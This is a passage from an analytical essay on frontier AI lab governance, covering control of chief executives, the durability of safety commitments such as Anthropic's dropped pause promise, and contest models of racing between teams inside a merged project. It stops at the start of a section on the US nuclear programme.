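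A good explanation would have helped the board less if it had decided to pause development. A long pause would threaten the value of employees' shares, and those who objected could carry on at another lab. Employees who want to slow down can't apply the same pressure by leaving, because the lab can continue without them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and OpenAI kept building larger models. The staff's ability to leave therefore makes a lab less likely to use its lead for safety. A national project that absorbed every domestic lab would leave researchers with fewer places to go, which would weaken their threat to quit but also the protection that threat gives them against a bad leader.

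### Who can dismiss a chief executive in 2026

The companies that lead AI development now have very different rules.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who controls that decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The commercial company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all the directors |
| Anthropic | The board, which has seven seats | A trust elects four directors; the founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote for the other three |
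| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the shareholder votes in 2025 |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had about 61 per cent of the shareholder votes in 2025 |
| xAI | In practice, only Elon Musk | Musk runs SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, and holds most of its votes |

OpenAI's checks are stronger on paper than they were in 2023. Since the company restructured in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to know enough to object. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though Zico Kolter, the foundation director who chairs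 the safety committee, does not. Under these rules, employees could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, divides control between its founders and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was a gamble on their character. He also said he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

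The Trust can have less power than its rights suggest if it leaves board seats empty. In early October it had filled only three of its four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The board had three other directors, so votes could tie, and the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Presumably he could break a tie over whether to pause training, but not one over his own dismissal.

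The founders' 50.1 per cent comes from a single share that the seven of them hold through a company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explained that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The founders therefore vote as a bloc only when a majority of them agree. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic's staff have some formal authority in a dispute like the one OpenAI's staff won by threatening to leave. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft likewise had no vote at OpenAI in 2023.

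### When one person has control

At Google, Page and Brin can win a shareholder vote together, but neither has a majority alone. Meta and xAI come closest to the unitary actor that the single-leader argument assumes. If Meta's directors tried to dismiss Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them and would not need a mediator like Nadella. An outsider can reasonably predict what Meta will do on an issue Zuckerberg cares about by asking what he wants.

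That gives the company settled aims, but the other conditions of unity still depend on what this person knows and does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss keeps the right to decide everything but loses real authority over whatever he or she has no time to study. Musk runs several large companies, so xAI's engineers may make many decisions that he would make differently. He also can't compel them to stay, and by February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

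A controlling shareholder can also change course without persuading anyone. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued publicly for releasing the weights of Meta's models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He may have had good reasons for the change, but a rival or government that had relied on his earlier position had no board or trust to appeal to.

Control of an AI company may pass to someone else. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to go to his children after his death, Axios reported. Altman was Musk's opponent in the case and had reason to make him look bad, but at any company with a controlling shareholder, someone will eventually inherit the votes. Anthropic's founders lose their share once fewer than three of them have been left at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then moves to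 staggered three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all the directors they elect in a single year. A successor at Meta or xAI could inherit the power to make promises for the company without sharing the intentions behind its earlier ones.

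## How long a lab's safety commitments last

A promise can fail even if the person who made it stays in charge. A plan that suits someone today may not suit them when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who analysed it in 1977, gave the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the government will want to protect them, and builders who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

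A lab's *safety commitments*, its public or legal promises to limit, test, pause or share control of its AI under stated conditions, have the same weakness. Suppose a lab promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. The lab immediately gains 5 units of value from the promise, because it attracts recruits and pleases regulators. The lab would lose 30 units by pausing, but it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it will need to, so its expected loss is 3. The lab therefore gains by promising, and may intend to keep its word. If a pause does become necessary, the lab has already had the benefit of promising and now faces the full loss of 30. It will keep the promise only if it would lose even more by breaking it.

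### From statements to statutes

The cost of breaking a promise depends partly on the form it takes.

| Form | What it takes to undo | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Another statement, or silence | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power |
| Published policy | The procedure the company set for itself | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Corporate charter | Usually a board resolution and a shareholder vote | A public benefit purpose |
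| Contract | The other party's consent, or damages | DeepMind's terms with Google |
| Regulator's condition | The regulator's consent, or a win in court | The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI |
| Statute | A new law, or a court ruling against the old one | California's frontier AI law of 2025 |

The order is only rough, because a contract is hard for one party to escape but easy for both to rewrite, even if outsiders were relying on it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. In October 2025 the two companies, without giving anyone else a say, extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after AGI.

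A statute can also depend on commitments that the developer itself can change. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law deters secret violations more than open changes.

### The odds of lasting five years

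Suppose a lab's promise ends if a new leader takes over, the lab gets a new owner or legal structure, or the lab revises its policy. If each event independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year, the promise lasts one year with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, and five years with probability 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. If each event ends the promise only half the time, the probability that it lasts five years is 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46.

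The rates are invented, and real events are not independent. A new owner may appoint a new chief executive, who then rewrites the policy. If the three events always happened together, in one year out of ten on average, the promise would survive five years with probability 0.59, compared with 0.21 if they were independent. But competition can cause all three events and also make the promise harder to keep, so the events tend to happen in the years when the promise matters most.

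Competition also affects every lab at once. Suppose three labs make the same promise, and each has a 0.21 chance of keeping it for five years. If the labs keep or break their promises independently, the chance that at least one keeps it is about 0.50. If the same pressure breaks all three promises together, the chance is still 0.21. A government with promises from several labs may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

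Policy revisions are much more common than the calculation assumes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) lists as in force since 8 July 2026, was the eighth revision in under three years. Most revisions did little to weaken the original promises, and some added new ones, so their content matters more than their number.

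### Six promises that changed

| Promise | Made | What changed | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: no military use, and an ethics board | January 2014 | Google ended talks on the lab's autonomy in 2021 | The owner's control |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 | Rivals and geopolitics |
| OpenAI: capped profits under nonprofit control | March 2019 | The caps ended in October 2025, but nonprofit control survived | Investors |
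| xAI: public benefit status | March 2023 | xAI gave it up by May 2024 | Unknown |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of its secured computing power for alignment | July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | Scarce chips and departing leaders |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026 | Rivals and weak regulation |

DeepMind's founders made their demands when they had the most bargaining power, before they sold their London lab to Google. Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board, but it never published who was on the board. The founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. By then Google was funding the lab and had forgiven £1.1 billion of its debt. The Wall Street Journal reported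 in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team. In May 2024 nearly 200 of the lab's staff signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published its own list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Five months later Google was one of the four labs that signed agreements with the Pentagon. Sundar Pichai had run Google throughout,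 and Hassabis had helped obtain the 2014 terms, so a change of leaders cannot explain the reversal.

OpenAI's pledge on computing power failed much faster. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning superintelligence. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share.

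Even full compliance would have meant less computing power than many readers assumed, because the words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. If a lab's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is less than 1 per cent of what it has three years later.

OpenAI's legal structure was harder to change. From 2019 the company capped its investors' profits, limiting the first investors to 100 times what they put in, and its nonprofit kept control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up that control. The company needed more capital, and SoftBank had reserved the right to cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have sued to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with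 both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring went through that October and removed the profit caps, but the attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee kept its power to halt a release, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. These conditions are much harder to escape than a promise in a blog post. But enforcement still depends on the two attorneys general, who would have to notice a breach and want to act on it, and who may lose their jobs at the next election.

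xAI began in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. It had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Elon Musk controlled all three companies, so each merger changed the structure without changing who decided. But xAI's promises came from xAI. In 2024 it had joined other labs in pledging to publish a safety framework and follow it, and SpaceX had not. Whether SpaceX feels bound by that pledge depends largely on Musk.

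### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy required Anthropic to reach set levels of protection before its models reached set levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like this one later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

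Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and regular risk reports. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto the text.

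Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for the change. It said that if one lab pauses while others press on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote of not "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the story is the standard example of a person solving their own time inconsistency. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

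Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this argument, but only if the careful lab has several close rivals. With two teams, a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader normally chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the leader binds itself to total safety, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent. If there is also a third team another 0.1 behind, the second team has to drop its safety level to 0.1 to hold off the third, and the chance of disaster returns to 90 per cent. Anthropic has more than one capable rival, so the three-team version is closer to its position.

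Anthropic also had evidence that detailed promises become outdated. Its first policy required tests every three months, which led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It also decided that reaching an early threshold for models able to copy themselves and act independently did not justify the safeguards the policy required. A lab that kept such rules forever would waste effort it could have put into better tests.

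These are good reasons for changing the tests, but they don't explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which it could have kept with better thresholds. The explanation has to be the argument about rivals, which was already available in 2023. A promise to pause that lapses whenever competitors keep going offers little protection during a race, when outsiders would most want it. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, before any pause had come due. Rivals and governments could therefore adjust, which they couldn't have done if the company had later quietly ignored its own rule.

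The timing still looks awkward, because Anthropic removed its promise less than nine months before the promise might have begun to bind. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version of its policy, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automated AI research. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold, under which AI helps to double the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on what it expected from future models. The old policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration, and required safeguards once that threshold was met. This sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic foresaw the date, but it is what time inconsistency would predict.

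In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to leaving such decisions to companies at all, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Anthropic largely agrees in principle, since it states in its policy that outside bodies should ideally judge whether frontier developers' safety arguments are good enough. They disagree about what a lab should do until such bodies have that power.

Since September 2026 Anthropic has made new promises unilaterally. Besides admitting the embedded evaluators, it has promised to wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), but for now it is about a thirteenth of the six-month delay that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner imagined.

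Amodei (2026) set out these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise to stop depends on that belief, and outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic should have abandoned that belief.

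### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Ordinary shareholders cannot easily punish it for caution, because the founders and the Trust can normally choose the whole board together. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026), so they could hardly claim to be surprised by a slowdown.

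This protects directors who want to keep a safety promise, but it does little to compel directors who don't. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance a public benefit corporation strikes, not the people it is supposed to benefit. Shareholders who sue a private company must hold at least 2 per cent of its stock, which at Anthropic would be worth billions of dollars. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. The listing makes a lawsuit easier to bring, but courts give directors so much latitude that it would still be hard to win. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come if that benefit became costly.

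Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is growing quickly and the payments are spread over time, so the company can probably afford them. But a long pause would cut the growth that is supposed to pay for the chips. If Anthropic can't keep both its contracts with suppliers and its promise to wait 14 days, the contracts will be much harder to break, because the promise is a voluntary announcement.

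Mowshowitz also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research, and that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic announced eleven days after its shares began trading, is weak evidence against the second claim.

The listing has improved the flow of information. A company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face lawsuits and penalties, so its lawyers have reason to check what it tells investors. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Anthropic used the next amendment to announce that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate notice on the company's website.

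### Promises that held

All six promises in the table are there because something happened to them. News outlets rarely report that a lab has kept its word for another year, so a collection of news stories would make labs look less reliable than they are. A fair test would list promises on the day the labs made them and follow every one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had one by then, although xAI's was a draft. xAI promised to revise it within three months and took about six.

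Anthropic has also kept some promises early. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

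Promises that were hard to keep are better evidence. On the same day that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Hegseth gave it an ultimatum over its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It kept both limits despite being blacklisted. Those limits were narrow, and anyone could see at once whether the company had given them up. A promise to pause until safeguards are "adequate" or risk is "contained" leaves a lab much more room to persuade itself that it doesn't need to pause yet.

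### Whether a secure lead would help

Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they withdrew their promises, so a supporter of the single-leader argument could reply that a lab with no close rival would have kept such promises. Anthropic included a form of that argument in version 3.0 of its policy. The company would delay development and deployment if it were "in the lead", meaning that it had or would soon have a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believed that its lead was significant.

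That is the third step of the single-leader argument, in which the leader uses part of its lead for safety. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and rivals don't disclose their best unreleased models, so clear evidence of a lead will be hard to get. Karpf thought in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, while Mowshowitz wrote a month later that it had struggled against OpenAI that summer. The board could also revise the section before it ever applied.

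Other promises failed for reasons that a lead would not have removed. When OpenAI pledged computing power to its alignment team in July 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of rival models, which did not catch up until about March 2024. Yet according to Fortune, the team did not get the promised chips. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers, which was how it made money from its lead. DeepMind's own parent company denied it the autonomy it sought. xAI gave up its public benefit status while it was still trying to catch up, so its case is weak evidence of what a leader would do.

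Amodei's first objection to a pause is that authoritarian states must not build very powerful AI first. A lead over other American labs would not remove that objection, because the leading lab would also need to be far ahead of those states, including China.

Competition also gives labs a reason to keep their promises. Amodei wrote that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This works only while good researchers have other labs to join. In the example of the lab that promised to pause, a secure lead would reduce the 30 units the lab loses by pausing, but it would also reduce what it loses by breaking its word, because disappointed staff and customers would have no comparable lab to turn to.

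## How teams inside one project can race each other

A lab with no close rival can still contain teams that race each other. Supporters of mergers hope that combining labs would end racing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agreed that a merger would reduce racing, but perhaps by less than it first seems, partly because there could still be "racing between teams within a single project".

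Teams compete mainly for chips. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations" were about how to divide its computing power. At Google DeepMind, access to chips influences what researchers work on, which leaders they side with and how fast they work, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Teams also compete for staff, credit and promotion. The most is at stake when they compete over who leads the project and which design it uses, because the choice of design can make years of a losing team's work useless.

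Most of these prizes favour whoever shows a result first. Andrew Dai, who used to work at Google's AI lab, said that researchers who want more chips often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model. A team that spends three months looking for faults in its model will have a weaker claim on the next batch of chips than a team that spends the time raising the model's test scores.

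### How much racing a merger removes

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of contests in 1980. In the original, rivals spend money or effort to win a prize. For AI teams, effort can stand for the safety a team gives up in order to go faster. Say that one team gives up *g* units of safety and all the teams together give up *G*. The team's chance of winning a prize worth *V* is its share of the total, *g/G*. Each unit also costs the team 1, because its members would rather not have accidents. Its expected gain is therefore:

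*V* × *g/G* − *g*

If a team gives up *g* units of safety and all the teams together give up *G*, one more unit raises that team's chance of winning by (*G* − *g*)/*G*². A team that values winning at *V* keeps cutting safety until *V*(*G* − *g*)/*G*² equals 1. With *n* equal teams, each gives up *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that adding a contestant lowers each contestant's effort but raises the total.

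| | Teams | Prize | Safety each gives up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 3 | 100 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Merged project, small internal prize | 5 | 30 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Merged project, large internal prize | 5 | 90 | 14.4 | 72 |
| Merged project with only two teams | 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 45 |

The merger greatly reduces the total safety given up if the internal prize is 30. If the prize is 90, the five teams together give up more safety than the three labs did. With five teams, the totals before and after the merger are equal at a prize of about 83.

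The total is the right measure if each team supplies one part of a single system, because every team's shortcuts end up in that system. If the teams build complete rival systems and the project uses only the winning team's, only that team's shortcuts matter. In that case, five teams competing for 90 are still safer than three separate labs, but two teams are slightly less safe.

The internal prize could be as high as 90, even though an ordinary promotion is worth much less than leadership of a whole market, because whoever runs a project far ahead of everyone else could gain enormous power. This prize grows with the project's lead, so a merger may remove rivals while raising the stakes for the teams that remain.

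The director of a project can also make speed count for less. In a more general version of the model, a team's chance of winning depends on *g* raised to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of one half, the five teams competing for 90 give up 36 units between them instead of 72. At zero, they give up nothing, because the director is in effect handing out chips by lottery. Naming a favourite also helps. Two evenly matched teams competing for 90 give up 22.5 units each, but if both know that one of them starts with a nine in ten chance of winning, they give up only 8.1 each. But the director then has to accept the favourite's design, even if it was the wrong choice.

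These calculations treat each team as one person, which repeats the unitary-actor assumption at the level of the team. Corchón also covers contests between groups in which each member decides how hard to work. If the winners split a cash prize equally and every unit of effort is equally burdensome, a team of ten puts in four times as much total effort as a team of forty, because each member's share is larger. If every member enjoys the whole prize, as they might when the project adopts their design, team size doesn't affect total effort. Large teams that share bonuses should therefore race less hard than small ones for money, but may race just as hard to get their design adopted.

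### What a common boss can do

Teams in one company, unlike separate labs, have someone above them who can call off a race. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through a market is costly. Inside a firm, a worker moves to another department because a manager orders it, not because the pay there has risen. Oliver Williamson later pointed out that courts will settle a contract dispute between two companies but generally refuse to hear one between two divisions of the same company, so the company's head has the last word. He also thought a firm's own auditors get more cooperation than outside auditors do.

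In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much a single decision about speed might reduce the chance of catastrophe. Gan modelled three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains by arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In the main scenario, the labs race through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption, but when Gan started from 25 per cent instead, the common rule still reduced the chance to about 4 per cent.

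Gan writes about labs, but a director who sets the pace for every team in a project serves the same purpose as the common rule. If the director lets each team leader choose a pace, the race continues between teams inside the project.

Ordering the teams to do more safety work is a poor substitute for controlling their speed. Gan raised the share of computing power that each lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs responded by raising their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance fell to 4 per cent.

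Sharing discoveries works much better in the model. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace the common rule sets. Competing companies have little reason to publish, and foreign rivals could read the results too. The director of a single project can order every team to work from the same code and keep it secret from outsiders. But if a team holds back its best result until the next meeting on chip allocation, part of the race returns.

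To stop the contest, a director needs to know which results the teams are hiding and how much care they are taking. A government trying to direct a lab has the same difficulty seeing how much effort goes into safety. The director also has to be able to cut off a team's chips, halt its training run and reject a winning design whose builders skipped their tests. Rejecting the design is probably the hardest, because by the time the director finds out about the skipped tests, the fast design exists and the careful one may be months away. Keeping a promise to reject shortcuts could then mean waiting those months.

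Williamson had a related doubt about mergers. A merged firm would always do at least as well as two separate ones if its head intervened only when that helped, but the head cannot convincingly promise to do that, because nobody inside the firm can enforce the promise. Dai described something similar at Google. In 2024, he said, the company paused some smaller research projects for about three months to keep a large training run going, and some people abandoned their work. His account suggests that a boss who controls the chips can stop a team.

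### Google before and after its merger

Google once used both of Coase's methods, the market and orders from above, in two AI labs. At Google Brain, in California, researchers received credits to buy chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. DeepMind, in London, had a more top-down structure. When Google merged the labs in April 2023, The Next Web described them as two camps with an internal rivalry.

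The merger gave the two labs a common boss, Demis Hassabis, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Fortune (2024) reported that Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Microsoft. In a later note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini. He also hoped that combining the machine-learning infrastructure teams would allow faster decisions and a smarter division of computing power. The merger may well have reduced racing between the two labs, but while outside rivals were close, their boss had a strong reason to use the saved effort to move faster.

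Google's researchers then had to compete for chips with the search business and paying cloud customers. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni said every chip had "three suitors". Woo and Liu report in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the shortage added to internal tensions and forced Google Cloud to turn down some outside customers. Analysts at SemiAnalysis concluded in 2026 that the cloud business had won its fight with the Gemini team. Google said it had a rigorous process for allocating computing power to its top priorities.

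London and California also remained rivals of a sort. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California and reports directly to Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said power was moving to California. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

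### Meta's reorganisations

Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs and appointed Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, as chief AI officer. By August the company was planning to divide the new organisation into four groups. It was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Wang told staff the purpose was to "accelerate" the work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.

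Wang himself ran one of the four, TBD Lab, which develops Meta's large language models. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the lab apart from the company's bureaucracy and placed it next to his own office. In terms of the Tullock contest, this made TBD Lab the favourite.

The rivalry continued in autumn 2025, when Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, and chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) summarises a New York Times report on the dispute, which also described a request to Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of another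 division, Reality Labs, to fund Wang's team. Meta disputes the request. The two sides disagreed about what the model was for, and neither was reportedly asking for more caution.

In 2026 Meta moved about 7,000 employees into a new Applied AI division and removed layers of management across the company. By September it was asking some of the division's engineers whether they would like to become managers again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*). A likely reason is that teams need people to coordinate them. Zuckerberg can overrule any team at Meta, but with fewer managers, he has fewer people to tell him when a team needs to be overruled.

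### Lost time, lost staff and safety

The reports give better evidence of harm to speed and morale than of harm to safety. Dai left Google because he could not get enough chips for his work on images. Anna Goldie, another researcher, left DeepMind even though it offered her more computing power to stay. She said that at her own company she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

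Google's delays had several causes. It missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro in summer 2026, which three engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One added that catching up "becomes political". Some sources in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) blamed the low morale on Google's military contract, and others blamed it on feeling a step behind competitors. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the contract, so his departure is not evidence that racing between teams caused harm.

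None of these reports traces a skipped test or an unsafe release to rivalry between teams. That is only mildly reassuring, because skipped tests are much harder for outsiders to see than missed deadlines and resignations. The nearest case is OpenAI's alignment team, which never received its promised share of computing power, according to Fortune (2024). Safety researchers there competed for chips and lost, which probably limited their research, though nobody has shown that it made a particular model more dangerous.

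Teams can also compete by lobbying the boss, which is one of the things Tullock's model was first used to study. When teams spend weeks arguing over budgets, they give up progress rather than safety, so the project's lead shrinks without any extra safety work getting done.

### Rival teams as inspectors

Competition can also make developers more careful. In the Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson listed several ways labs might compete on safety. Labs have reason to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Scrutiny should work even better inside one project, where a director can let each team examine its rival's code and test results. A rival team knows where to look for faults and wants to find them. It may also exaggerate what it finds, so the director needs someone outside both teams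 to check its claims.

Separate teams can also protect a project against its director's mistakes. When Brain and DeepMind merged, Data Center Dynamics quoted Hassabis crediting the two teams together with advances ranging from deep reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 partly because he thought reinforcement learning was the next frontier and was not sure Google would pursue it. If a project approves only one design and that design turns out to be hard to control, it has no second team already working on an alternative.

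Whether this rivalry harms safety depends largely on what the prize rewards. If a director could measure real safety work, not just passed tests, and gave the prize of 90 to the team that did the most of it, the same five teams would add 72 units of safety instead of giving them up. The US government created a rivalry of this kind in 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

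## Rivalry inside the early US nuclear weapons programme

Los Alamos and Livermore were two of many rivals inside the US nuclear weapons programme, which once had the kind of lead that advocates of a single AI leader want. The United States began building an atomic bomb in earnest in 1942, dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and had no nuclear-armed competitor until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That four-year lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner considered comfortable.

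### One general in charge

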